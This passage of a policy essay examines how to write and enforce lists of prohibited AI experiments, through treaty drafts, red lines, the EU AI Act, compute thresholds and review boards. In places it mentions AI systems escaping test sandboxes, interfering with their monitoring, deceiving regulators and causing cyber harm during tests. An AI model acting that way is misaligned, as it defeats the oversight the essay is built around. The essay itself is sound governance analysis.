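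- better methods of training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly increase its capabilities towards superintelligence or dramatically reduce the computation required;
- methods of spreading training across many places so that it could escape monitoring, or of evading the compute thresholds;
- advances in manufacturing AI chips or their components;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

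The article exempts research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for particular tasks, as long as it does not advance general abilities. This exemption protects much useful work, but it would also cover most of the biological models that worry Pannu and colleagues, including one that predicts how a virus could escape immunity. The two lists address different hazards, so neither could replace the other.

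Article VIII would also not cover many of the experiments that have alarmed people. The search that produced 40,000 toxic molecules was an application of AI to chemistry. Training a small model to deceive its users would not bring superintelligence any closer. The treaty's limit on training runs might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but Article VIII does not restrict cyber evaluations.

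### Controlled, prohibited and open to revision

A Research Controls division, with a representative from each member country, would decide whether research in the four categories is controlled or prohibited. Controlled research would be legal, but governments would monitor it and make it available to the division for review. They would have to prevent prohibited research, and could not fund, host, teach or publish it.

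The draft does not specify which research falls on each side of that boundary. The division could interpret the boundary, move it or change the definition of restricted research, because conditions had changed or because a researcher, organisation or member country had asked. This would let it respond to a new training method much faster than governments could renegotiate a treaty. It would also leave researchers unsure whether a project that was lawful when they started would still be lawful when they finished.

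The commentary on Article VIII makes the boundary less clear because it describes a broader prohibition than the article does. The article covers "significant" gains in capability and "dramatic" savings in computation, but the commentary describes a ban on all research that might make AI more capable or more efficient to train. A method that reduced the computation needed for training by 5% would probably be lawful under the article but not under the commentary.

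An earlier draft, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, covers even more research. The two versions treat chip research the same way but differ on several other points.

| Subject | Earlier website draft | Draft of November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Better training methods | Improvements to the methods behind frontier models that raise capability or efficiency | Only significant gains towards superintelligence or dramatic savings |
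| Training outside large data centres | Any method optimised for widely available or consumer hardware | Methods that would allow superintelligence outside monitored facilities, or evade the thresholds |
| AI that does not use machine learning | All research into other approaches | Only research that would materially advance superintelligence or undermine verification |
| Specific applications | No exemption | Exempt if they do not advance general abilities |

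Suppose a student finds a better way to train a speech recogniser on a home computer. The website's *Article VIII* would restrict the work because of the hardware. She could probably continue under the later draft, unless her method also worked for training much more general systems. The later wording is a clear improvement, but someone would have to predict how far a new method will carry over to other uses.

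### Checking what researchers do

Article IX would require each country to assign an agency to communicate with researchers who work near the boundary of restricted research. The agency would explain the rules, punish violations and provide a secure way to report accidental discoveries. To check that countries complied, American and Chinese officials would interview people who had worked on restricted topics or were working in nearby fields. The Research Controls division could also monitor these people's employment and place auditors inside selected organisations.

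Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because few people can do the most advanced work. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and tens of millions may have basic technical knowledge. A large secret project would need many specialists and chips, which intelligence agencies might notice. Scher and colleagues concede that a few people working on a new approach with ordinary computers would be much harder to find.

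The most obvious objection is to the surveillance of researchers. The website's version of *Article IX* would monitor their "whereabouts" as well as their employment. The November draft omits "whereabouts", but foreign officials could still question a scientist because of work she did lawfully years earlier. Her own government might observe the interview, but the draft does not require this.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a government could abuse these powers, but argue that the present course carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule because a handful of people could end up controlling superintelligence. They suggest narrow legal authority, multilateral control and transparency as safeguards. Their comparison is persuasive only to someone who already believes that superintelligence is likely and would concentrate power in this way, while the intrusion into researchers' lives would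 be certain and immediate.

The ban would also discourage lawful research. Because it extends to teaching and publication, a cautious university might avoid anything close to the boundary. Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea". They hope that the damage outside AI will be negligible, but accept that the rules may have to be fairly broad within it. In a footnote, they suggest that countries might consider treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. That would make many researchers avoid lawful work near the boundary, wherever it was drawn.

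They defend the ban as necessary for three reasons. First, steady improvements would eventually make ordinary computers dangerous, and monitoring everyone's computer would be worse than restricting a small field. Second, sudden advances might give no warning. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the required computation by a factor of 7.2. Third, approaches other than today's machine learning might need far fewer chips. If the aim is to prevent superintelligence for decades, this reasoning is sound and a treaty that limited only chips would probably fail, but the reasoning does not show that the danger is great enough to justify the aim.

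Scher and colleagues cite the Asilomar agreement and American controls on nuclear information and cryptography as precedents. Asilomar is a helpful comparison because its restrictions, like the proposed ban, were meant to last only until the work became safe. They suggest that countries might lift the ban after years of success in making AI reliably follow human intentions, among other conditions. But Asilomar put off a few experiments in a young field, and scientists agreed to it themselves. Cryptography could equally serve as a warning, because the United States controlled encryption as a defence article until 1996, which held back a technology that ordinary banking and shopping now depend on.

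Scher and colleagues acknowledge that there is currently no political will for the treaty. They propose starting with confidence-building measures and adding restrictions in stages.

### Red lines and the EU AI Act

Statements about "red lines" for AI have attracted broader support than any of these lists, partly because they are less specific about research. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing agreed on five things that AI systems should not do or be able to do:

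- copy or improve themselves without explicit human approval and help;
- take actions that unduly increase their power and influence;
- substantially help people to design weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out cyberattacks on their own that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm;
- consistently mislead their designers or regulators about whether they might cross the other lines.

These lines concern a system's behaviour and abilities, so a developer could cross one by accident and learn of it only when testing the finished model. The line on self-improvement is the closest to a restriction on a specific experiment, since a laboratory could decide in advance not to let a model modify itself unsupervised, but it would still allow the experiment with human approval. The line on cyberattacks covers the kind of harm that OpenAI's agents might have caused in July 2026, but the company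 could not have used it to determine which test to cancel or how strong the sandbox had to be.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, published in September 2025 during the UN General Assembly, asked governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026. Its organisers left the exact lines to governments but offered examples, such as bans on using AI to command nuclear weapons or conduct mass surveillance. Most of the examples concern how people use AI or what a system does. This makes agreement easier, because a country can reject mass surveillance without deciding which algorithms its universities may study.

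Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, is a binding list of eight prohibited practices. They include harmful manipulation, social scoring, predicting crimes solely from a person's profile, and, except for medical or safety reasons, inferring the emotions of workers or students. For most of these practices, the ban applies to putting a system on the market, putting it into service for the prohibited purpose, or using it. Authorities can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

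Article 2 of the Act exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Pannu and colleagues point out that this puts models used only for science outside the Act's oversight. A separate exemption covers research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or enters service, even if the developer intends to sell it. It does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so a company could not rely on it to try out an emotion detector on its staff.

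Article 5 prohibits systems that use biometric data to infer an individual's sexual orientation. A European university could still repeat the study of faces and sexual orientation purely as research, subject to data protection law and other rules, but a company that sold the resulting software to make such inferences would break the law.

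## Why is a list of prohibited AI experiments hard to write?

A list of prohibited AI experiments is only useful if researchers can tell, before they start work, whether it covers their project. It must also not prohibit the many harmless projects that use the same tools. Biologists have been trying to write a list like this for their own field for fifty years, and the job is harder for AI in several ways.

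### One method, many uses

Suppose a company trains a model to find security flaws in software by rewarding it for each flaw it finds. Software firms could use the model to repair their products, and criminals could use it to break into those products. Training by reward is called reinforcement learning, and engineers also use it to teach robots to walk and to make chatbots more helpful. A ban on the method would stop all this work, but a ban on the application, such as "AI for attacking computer networks", would let the company train the same model and sell it as a repair tool.

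AI researchers find it hard to define dual-use work. In *Thorny Roses*, Kaffee, Arora and colleagues (2023) asked people who work on language technology whether they agreed with defining it as any task that someone can intentionally use for harm as well as for its main application. Of the 48 people who completed the survey, 56% agreed with the definition, but most found it too vague and wanted to know what "task" and "harmful" meant. They also rated how vulnerable their own work was to misuse on a scale from 1 to 5, and the averages ranged from 2.7 for searching and mining text to 4.3 for applied language technology, with wide variation within each field. The sample was small, but the results suggest that a list of hazardous fields would not help much, because the hazard depends on the particular task.

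The best answer is to name a combination of features, as US officials did when they required both a listed agent and a listed effect. A rule might cover training a model to design viral proteins using data on which mutations help a virus spread. Few people outside virology would do this, so most AI research could carry on as before. This works less well for the flaw-finding model, because defenders and attackers want the same skill and can train a model on the same code to get it.

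Drafters could try to target generality, for example by banning any system that still works well when applied to an unrelated field. But that would also ban good general methods of compressing images or correcting errors. Drafters can largely avoid this problem in specialised fields such as biology, but for general-purpose models it remains almost as serious as it first appears.

### Skills that appear only after training

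A developer who trains a larger general-purpose model expects it to be better than the last one but may not know at which tasks, whereas a virologist who tries to make a virus more transmissible knows what she is looking for. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous abilities. To comply with a rule against training a model that can attack networks by itself, a developer would therefore have to predict whether the model will be able to do so.

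Researchers can make some predictions. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI performance. They assumed that a model's score on a test depends on its capability *C* and the test's difficulty *D*:

score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

Here σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, and α, which is fitted for each test, sets how steeply the score rises. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of the test scores 50%. On this scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. This trend is regular enough to give a government a rough idea of how capable next year's models will be.

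The forecasts are less reliable for particular skills. On one coding benchmark, the formula predicted too high a score for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and too low a one for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that companies train their models for different strengths. A list of hazards would depend on particular skills, and a new model could match its overall forecast yet be unexpectedly good at designing pathogens.

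Users can make a finished model more capable by letting it reason for longer, having it produce many answers and pick the best, or giving it documents to consult. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that such techniques can greatly change a model's risks without any more training.

Forecasts are good enough to show which training runs need watching, but not which to prohibit. Developers usually save copies of a model during training, so a rule could require them to test these copies and stop if a hazardous skill appeared. They would then need to predict only the next stage of training, which is much easier than predicting the result of the whole run.

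### Tests that are hazardous themselves

Testing a model can itself cause harm, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. But a developer who is forbidden to run a test still has the model and knows less about it.

One response is to prevent anyone from training the model. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that governments would probably have to do this for catastrophically dangerous models, because a country could never prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy. The weights of the largest openly published models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. These are good reasons to act early, but governments would still have to test weaker models to judge which training runs to forbid.

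A list of prohibited experiments is more useful if it separates tests that measure a skill from tests that add one. Asking an existing model questions about virology does not make it more capable. Fine-tuning the model on pathogen data to see how good it could become creates a more dangerous model, and typically takes less than 1% of the computation used in the original training. A rule could allow the questions in a secure setting and require permission for the fine-tuning. Developers can also test parts of a dangerous task separately, although a model that passes every part may still be unable to combine them.

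Some tests are too hazardous to run, such as making a virus to check whether a model's design for it works. Banning these tests is reasonable if developers must then assume the design works and keep the safeguards they would use for a model known to be dangerous. Nobody would then benefit from not knowing the result, but some harmless models would be restricted unnecessarily.

### Could the list help an attacker?

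A list precise enough for researchers to follow might also give someone ideas for a weapon. Hagendorff uses Bostrom's term "idea hazard" for the risk that people may try a harmful use of machine learning just because they found out it was possible. He expects this risk to grow as ready-made software lets people with little expertise do what once took a specialist.

Most entries would reveal little that is useful to an attacker. The US Government has published its list of seven hazardous effects since 2012, and a terrorist could work out without it that a more transmissible virus would be worse. The difficult part is the method, which a list can leave out. For example, an entry on "models that design genetic sequences to evade screening" names a goal without explaining how to reach it.

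A few entries would need more careful wording. If a researcher discovered that a cheap public dataset gave an ordinary model a dangerous skill, a rule that named the dataset would come close to telling readers how to build such a model. Scher and colleagues point to American nuclear law as a precedent. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 restricted all data on making or using atomic weapons unless officials released it, so Congress could name the subject without describing the physics. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets agencies forbid inventors from disclosing the contents of a patent application.

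Keeping the list secret creates other problems, because scientists cannot obey rules they aren't allowed to read and outsiders cannot check whether officials apply them sensibly. It is also unclear whether the US Constitution allows the government to restrict information that private citizens produce. A 1979 case against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to explain how a hydrogen bomb works, might have settled this, but the government dropped it.

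This is the weakest objection to a list, because drafters can publish the general category and name a contact whom researchers can ask in confidence about a particular dataset or method.

### Banning a result or banning a technique

A ban can prohibit a result or a technique. A ban on a result may give researchers no clear warning before they break it. An extreme example is a ban on any AI that could lead to human extinction. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* argues that nobody would be left to enforce such a ban once someone had clearly broken it. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most mental work.) The essay proposes modeling AI law on nuclear controls, which use measurable warning points such as 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of highly enriched uranium. Its examples for AI are a system's ability to copy itself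 without help, acquire resources on a large scale, or deceive people systematically.

These tests would apply long before extinction, but they still depend on an experiment's results. An inspector can weigh plutonium before anyone builds a bomb, whereas a developer finds out that a model deceives people only after training it.

In *What could a policy banning AGI look like?* (2024), the blogger tsvibt asks a lawyer whether vague definitions are really a problem, since the law uses them all the time. The lawyer replies that society can survive a court's mistake about whether a killing was murder or manslaughter, but perhaps not a mistake about AGI. A ban on AGI would also probably rely on fines, at least at first, and companies might plan around these as they do around taxes. This argument is persuasive against a vague ban with modest fines. It matters less when the rule only requires researchers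 to report a project or ask permission, because a mistake then only delays their work.

Rules against a technique are clearer than rules against a result, but easier to avoid. If a law forbade fine-tuning a model on examples of malicious code, a developer could put the same examples in the model's prompt without changing its weights. She could also train a new model on the outputs of one that is already good at attacks, which is called distillation. If lawmakers then banned every method of making a model better at attacks, they would again be banning a result.

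The July 2026 policy on biological research partly avoids this problem because it covers results that researchers seek as well as those they achieve. A researcher knows her own aim in advance, so a rule against pursuing a listed result gives her fair warning whatever technique she chooses. If she lies about her aim, she knowingly breaks the rule. The problem remains for results nobody intended. It is unfair to punish a researcher for a result she could not have foreseen, but a rule can still require her to stop when it occurs.

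### Compute thresholds

A compute threshold is the nearest thing AI has to an agent list. Both apply because of what goes into an experiment, so a researcher can check before starting. Two such thresholds are in force:

- The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.
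- California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Developers must publish information about their models and report critical safety incidents.

A 2023 US executive order also set a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with a lower threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. These thresholds determined which developers had extra duties, but none prohibited a training run.

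The case for compute thresholds is largely practical. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year, so a high threshold affects almost no one else. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds that regulators can measure computation objectively and act early.

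Like agent lists, compute thresholds are a poor guide to danger. A small model trained on pathogen data may be more hazardous than a large one trained to translate novels. Developers can also obtain a capable model without much training of their own through distillation, in which a new model learns from an existing one. Epoch AI's essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Anson Ho, February 2026) gives the early example of DistilBERT, a language model that kept 97% of the capabilities of the model it learned from, using about 3% of the computation.

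Counting the computation used to run models, as well as to train them, would close some of the gap. However, *Beyond Training* (2026) warns that a fixed limit on the computation used to run models would become less effective over time, just as a limit on training would. The computation needed for a given AI skill keeps falling, whereas anthrax stays about as dangerous from year to year.

### How quickly a threshold goes out of date

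If efficiency improves threefold each year, then after three years developers can match a model that took 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP with 1/27 as much computation, about 3.7 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. At sixfold a year, they need 1/216 as much, about 4.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. In both cases the new model falls well below the EU's threshold, although it is as capable as the old one.

Published estimates support both rates. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a rate of roughly threefold a year, so a model that needed 10,000 advanced chips in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 in 2024. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites an estimate of about sixfold for modern models. Ho's best guess in the Epoch essay is tenfold, and he gives an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

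| Yearly gain in efficiency | Basis | FLOP needed after three years, starting from 10<sup>25</sup> | Time on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | Low end of Ho's range | 1.25 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 2.5 years |
| 3× | *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | 3.7 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 9 months |
| 6× | Estimate cited in *From AGI to ASI* | 4.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 5 weeks |
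| 10× | Ho's best guess | 10<sup>22</sup> | 1 week |
| 50× | High end of Ho's range | 8 × 10<sup>19</sup> | Under 2 hours |

The last column extends a calculation by Scher and colleagues, who found that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips could perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations in 7.3 days. Together, those chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, and the treaty they propose would allow no larger cluster outside a monitored facility. The times are illustrative, because a cluster that small might not have enough memory for the model.

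The estimates vary so widely because the evidence is poor. Companies often don't disclose how much computation they used, and models soon score so highly on a benchmark that it no longer separates them. Many estimates therefore come from fitting a line to a handful of models. Ho found estimates from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, none of which fully captured improvements made after the main training run. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates about 3.5-fold by a different method, but takes one important quantity from only two families of models. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at the cheapest model to reach each level of capability and averages the trends using subjective weights.

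There is also some doubt about what these figures measure. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that much of the efficiency gain came from applying a few good methods at larger scale. In its experiments, the transformer's advantage over an older design grew from 6.3-fold at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. If the same holds for frontier models, a limit on the size of training runs might also slow the efficiency gains that undermine the limit. But the experiments stopped at 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, far below the scale of a frontier model.

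Meanwhile, the largest training runs keep growing. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites growth of about 4.1-fold a year in the compute used to train notable models. At that rate, a company whose largest run is 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP today will reach about 7 × 10<sup>26</sup> in three years. A fixed threshold will then cover many runs that are small by the standards of the time and miss efficient new models as capable as those it once covered.

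Regulators can lower the threshold over time. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes doing this through reviews at least once a year. But a lower threshold covers more developers, so the rule gradually loses its main attraction, that it affects only a few large companies. Barnett expects the approach to become unworkable if someone can eventually train a catastrophically dangerous model on a single consumer chip. Compute thresholds are still useful for deciding whom to watch over the next few years, but they are a weak basis for a permanent ban.

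### Screening 10,000 proposals

Even a well-written list will produce many false alarms if hazardous experiments are rare. Suppose researchers submit 10,000 proposals, of which 10 are hazardous, and reviewers using a broad list flag 90% of the hazardous proposals and 5% of the harmless ones. They will flag 9 hazardous proposals and about 500 harmless ones. Fewer than 2% of the flagged proposals are hazardous, even though the reviewers judged about 95% of all proposals correctly.

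A second review would help. If a more expert group examined the 509 flagged proposals with the same error rates, it would stop about 8 of the hazardous ones and only 25 harmless ones.

A narrower list would help even if the reviewers' judgement did not improve. Suppose it covers only biological models, which account for 500 of the proposals and 8 of the 10 hazardous ones. Reviewers would catch about 7 hazardous proposals and flag 25 harmless ones, because hazards are more common in that group. But they would never see the two hazardous proposals from other fields.

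| Procedure | Hazardous proposals stopped | Hazardous proposals missed | Harmless proposals stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad list | 9 | 1 | 500 |
| Broad list and second review | 8 | 2 | 25 |
| Narrow list | 7 | 3 | 25 |
| Narrow list and second review | 6 | 4 | 1 |

With a second review, the broad list stops about two more hazardous experiments than the narrow list, but experts must examine 509 proposals instead of about 32. If each proposal takes three working days, the broad list needs about seven full-time experts, while the narrow list needs one for less than half a year. Hiring seven experts is worthwhile if a missed experiment could start a pandemic, but hard to justify if it would only damage a chatbot company's reputation.

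These figures are invented, and the real ones could be worse. Nobody knows how many AI proposals are hazardous, and a 90% catch rate is optimistic because a model's skills may be unknown before training. The second review would also help less if both groups relied on the same misleading description. In the survey by Kaffee and colleagues, only 46% of respondents thought about dual use often or always in their own work, so some researchers might omit a hazard because they had never considered it.

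### Comparing the remedies

Narrow, domain-specific lists are the best basis for outright bans. They reduce false alarms and suit fields where experts already agree on the worst outcomes, as they largely do for pathogens. But they miss hazards in fields nobody listed, and a general-purpose model may have skills in all of those fields.

Sorting experiments into tiers reduces the harm from misclassifying them. The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals into three schedules, with the strictest controls on those that have few uses except as weapons. AI rules could similarly prohibit a few experiments, require permission for more, and require only notice of the rest. A researcher whose harmless project was wrongly placed in the bottom tier would only have to file a form, but would have to abandon the project if it was placed in the top tier. The top tier therefore needs precise wording, though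 vaguer wording is tolerable near the bottom.

A body with the power to update the list could address hazards and methods that the drafters did not know about, but it would have to work quickly. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, a compute threshold reviewed annually may be out by a factor of 10 before each review. One reviewed every four years, the longest interval allowed under the July 2026 policy, could be out by a factor of 10,000. Frequent changes would make it harder for researchers to plan, and companies would lobby the body to remove entries that affected them. Kaffee and colleagues cite an older warning that people may misuse laws against dangerous science for parochial interests, so the body should have to publish its reasons.

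Of these remedies, only a duty to stop when a warning sign appears deals directly with surprises. The signs could include a model reaching a computer outside its test environment, interfering with its monitoring, or scoring above a set level on a test of hazardous skills. Stopping a training run is less disruptive than cancelling it, because the developer can resume from a saved copy if the warning proves false, so it is reasonable to set the warnings to trigger early.

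The duty depends on somebody noticing the sign and being willing to act. OpenAI's staff let their test continue after an alert in June 2026. A company would need to name a person who must stop the work, and someone outside the project should decide when it can restart. Miotti's draft treaty would have countries regularly rehearse their plans for halting dangerous AI development, and companies could rehearse halting their own training runs. A rehearsal would show whether the person on call can switch off the chips, even at night.

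## Could review boards approve or refuse AI experiments?

Any rule on hazardous AI experiments needs someone to decide whether a project breaks it. Universities already have boards that make such decisions about medical trials and genetic engineering, and some boards now review AI research too. A board's power depends on which harms its members may consider, when they see the project, and what they can withhold if they object.

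Suppose a university group wants to fine-tune an openly available model to break into computer networks, so it can find out which defences work. The group will keep the model in a sandbox, recruit no volunteers and publish a paper. Five existing kinds of board would treat this project quite differently.

| Board | Harms it may consider | When it sees a project | What it can withhold | Would it cover the network project? |
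|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional review board (US) | Risks to the study's participants | Before data collection | Approval to begin | No, because there are no participants |
| Institutional biosafety committee (US) | Infection or release from biological work | Usually before the work starts | Approval to begin | No, because there is no organism |
| Stanford's Ethics and Society Review | Harm to society, including misuse | Before the grant money arrives | Its support for the grant | Yes, if a participating programme funds it |
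| Conference ethics reviewers | Harmful methods, data, releases and uses | After most of the work | Support for publication | Yes, but only once the group submits a paper |
| German committees for security-relevant research | Misuse that could harm people, property or the environment | Before or during the work | A favourable opinion | Yes, if someone refers it |

### Boards that protect human subjects

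An institutional review board (IRB) protects the people whom researchers study. The system developed in response to abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis study, whose doctors withheld treatment from Black men for decades. In studies an IRB covers, researchers cannot collect data or pay participants until it approves their plan, and they must return to it if the design changes (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, *ESR*, 2021). The federal regulation, *Protection of Human Subjects* (e-CFR), also has a section on suspending or ending approval.

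This regulation, known as the Common Rule, limits what the board may weigh. Under Section 46.111, members compare the risks to participants with the benefits to them and the importance of the knowledge the research may produce. But members "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". The rule gives effects on public policy as an example.

This limit is reasonable, since almost any finding could eventually harm somebody, and without the limit a board could block a study because its members disliked the political implications. But most concerns about AI misuse are about these later effects. *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers* (2024) notes that IRBs deliberately avoid considering such dangers, often because the law requires it.

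Most AI projects never reach this test. Bernstein and colleagues report that IRBs like Stanford's do not count a study of an algorithm as research on human subjects, so they decline to review it. The sentence on long-range effects would not clearly exclude an accident during the work, such as a model attacking a company's servers. But the board would have no reason to consider such an accident, because the company is not a research participant.

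An IRB would review a study in which volunteers used a chatbot to plan the production of a virus. It would check that the volunteers had consented and were safe, but it would have to ignore the possibility that the published results would show a terrorist which chatbot was most helpful.

Institutions can choose to review more than the Common Rule requires. Microsoft Research has run an ethics programme since 2013 that also considers effects on communities and societies. *Human participants in AI research* (2023) lists it among several bodies outside the IRB system, along with a committee that Google DeepMind set up in 2019. A university could create a separate board to review the risk of AI misuse without waiting for Congress or the health department to change the Common Rule.

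### The biosafety committee as a model

Institutional biosafety committees are a closer fit because they consider people outside the study. Their job is to prevent accidents such as a virus infecting a technician and then spreading through a town, even though none of the victims would be research participants. Under NIH's Guidelines, committee members check that the laboratory's containment suits the experiment.

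An equivalent committee for the network project would examine the sandbox before the group switched on the model. It could use the tiers in NIH's draft policy. One member might approve tests of weak models, while the full committee reviewed tests of stronger models and those of the most capable models also needed an outside body's approval. If a model escaped, the group would have to report it within 24 hours.

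Biosafety committees can consult published risk groups and containment levels, but AI researchers have no agreed equivalent for matching a model to a sandbox. A committee reviewing AI experiments would therefore have to rely on its members' opinions.

Biosafety committees also deal mainly with accidents, and American institutions assessed the risk of misuse in separate reviews of dual-use research of concern (DURC). Local approval may leave people outside the institution uninformed, as happened with the disputed coronavirus experiments at Boston University.

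### Stanford's condition on grants

Stanford University set up its Ethics and Society Review in 2020 to cover the risks that IRBs must ignore. Researchers seeking a grant from the university's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) must complete the review before they get the money. Bernstein and colleagues, who designed the review, tied it to grants because grant funding is one of the few points at which a university has much influence over AI researchers.

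Applicants first write a statement of at least a page on the risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. They must also explain which design decisions will reduce those risks. Bernstein and colleagues added this second requirement after early applicants named a risk and then just argued that it was unlikely.

After the institute chooses the proposals it wants to fund, at least two academics from different fields read each one and rate their concern from 1 to 5. The panel discusses the most worrying cases, then either clears a project or asks for a response. As a last resort, the panel can recommend against funding, but the institute makes the final decision.

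In the first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It asked for a response on all six large grants and 10 of the 35 smaller ones (39% of the total). It eventually supported every project. On 26 of the 35 smaller projects, panel members raised a risk that the applicants had not mentioned. This is a fairly strong argument for having outsiders read proposals, even if they never refuse one.

Researchers from 23 of the smaller projects answered a survey. All were willing to go through the review again, although 37% of those whose projects had passed at once would do so only if they had to. Of all respondents, 58% felt that the review had influenced their project's design. The sample was small, and Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77% for that figure. In longer interviews with 16 researchers, four named a concrete change they had made, such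 as rebuilding the project around privacy.

Another limit of the evaluation is that nobody measured the researchers' attitudes before the review, and a few had applied for the grant partly because it included a review. The first year also doesn't show what the panel would do with a project that no safeguard could make acceptable, because no such project came up.

Some of the safeguards were rather weak. One team proposed models for analysing satellite and other remote images, and acknowledged that authoritarian states might use them for surveillance. The team argued that such states already had the data to build their own models, and promised to focus on sustainability, though this promise wouldn't bind anyone else who downloaded the models. The panel doubted that acknowledging the risk would do much to reduce it, but cleared the project without asking for a reply.

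By November 2024, the review had covered more than 160 proposals from over 250 researchers, worth more than $67 million (Stanford HAI, 2024). Reviewers identified a risk of deliberate misuse in 61% of the institute's projects. At that rate, a board that refused every project with such a risk would stop nearly 100 of the 160 proposals. The finding supports asking every applicant about misuse, but a board that can refuse projects needs a narrower test for refusal.

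One of the later projects resembles the search that produced 40,000 toxic molecules. The researchers wanted to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic, and the examples in the application form made them realize that someone could use their tool to design poisons. They planned to state the tool's proper uses and monitor who used it, but the panel wanted more. The researchers consulted federal policymakers, companies and other scientists, and concluded that existing guidance was inadequate. They went back to the panel, which began to develop a framework for addressing the misuse of AI in biomedicine. Stanford's process at least raised the problem before the work began, unlike in the earlier case.

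Stanford HAI described this review in a submission to the US National Science Foundation, which had asked how to include ethics in its funding decisions. The submission does not mention any other university with a similar review. Stanford HAI suggested adding one or two reviewers to existing panels, since a separate process might take more time. The foundation already asks applicants about the broader impacts of their work. But *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) points out that funders tend to word such requirements in terms of public benefit, which gives applicants little reason to mention harm.

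### Conference review comes too late

Machine-learning researchers publish much of their work at conferences, and since 2020 the largest have introduced ethics statements, checklists and extra reviews. Ordinary reviewers can flag a paper if they are worried about its data, methods, release or possible misuse. In 2021 the NeurIPS conference accepted several papers on condition that their authors addressed ethical concerns, and rejected one paper on ethical grounds.

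The best evidence on the effect of these flags comes from *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026), a study of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). ICLR publishes its reviews and all submissions, including rejected ones. Reviewers flagged 107 papers in 2022 and 1,100 in 2026. From 2021 to 2026 they flagged 2,498 of 47,893 submissions, or about 5%, although the 2021 records do not include flags. The flags cover six categories, including privacy and discrimination, so only some concern dangerous uses.

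Nishi and colleagues then found 446 flagged papers that ICLR had rejected or the authors had withdrawn, and that later appeared elsewhere. They compared each ICLR submission with the later version.

| Change after the flag | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No visible response to the concern | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly different wording, such as a longer discussion of harms | 153 | 34% |
| Different methods or procedures | 76 | 17% |

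The substantial changes in the 76 papers included adding safety evaluations, removing personal identifiers and restricting access to data. Some authors might have made these changes anyway, but the study could not count anyone who abandoned a project because of a flag. It therefore gives only a rough idea of the flags' effect.

Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped the concessions after the conference rejected the paper. The next conference had different reviewers, who might not notice the problem. In most of the 25 cases that Nishi and colleagues read in full, only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern. Nishi and colleagues propose that authors should have to disclose earlier ethics flags when they resubmit a paper, and that conferences should require an ethics submission before authors run their main experiments.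 The first proposal would take little effort and is probably worthwhile. The second would give conferences a role similar to that of Stanford's panel, but with far more projects to review.

Without a change of this kind, a conference sees the network project only after the group has trained the model and run the attack. If the model escaped during the test, rejecting the paper would not undo any damage to servers. A late review can still help decide whether the group should release the model or describe its methods in full, if the group has not already posted them online.

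Flags can also be abused. A rival could raise one to gain several months. *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024) warns that an extra review can delay a decision and put some authors at a disadvantage, so organisers should consider the motives of whoever objects.

### Would researchers refer themselves?

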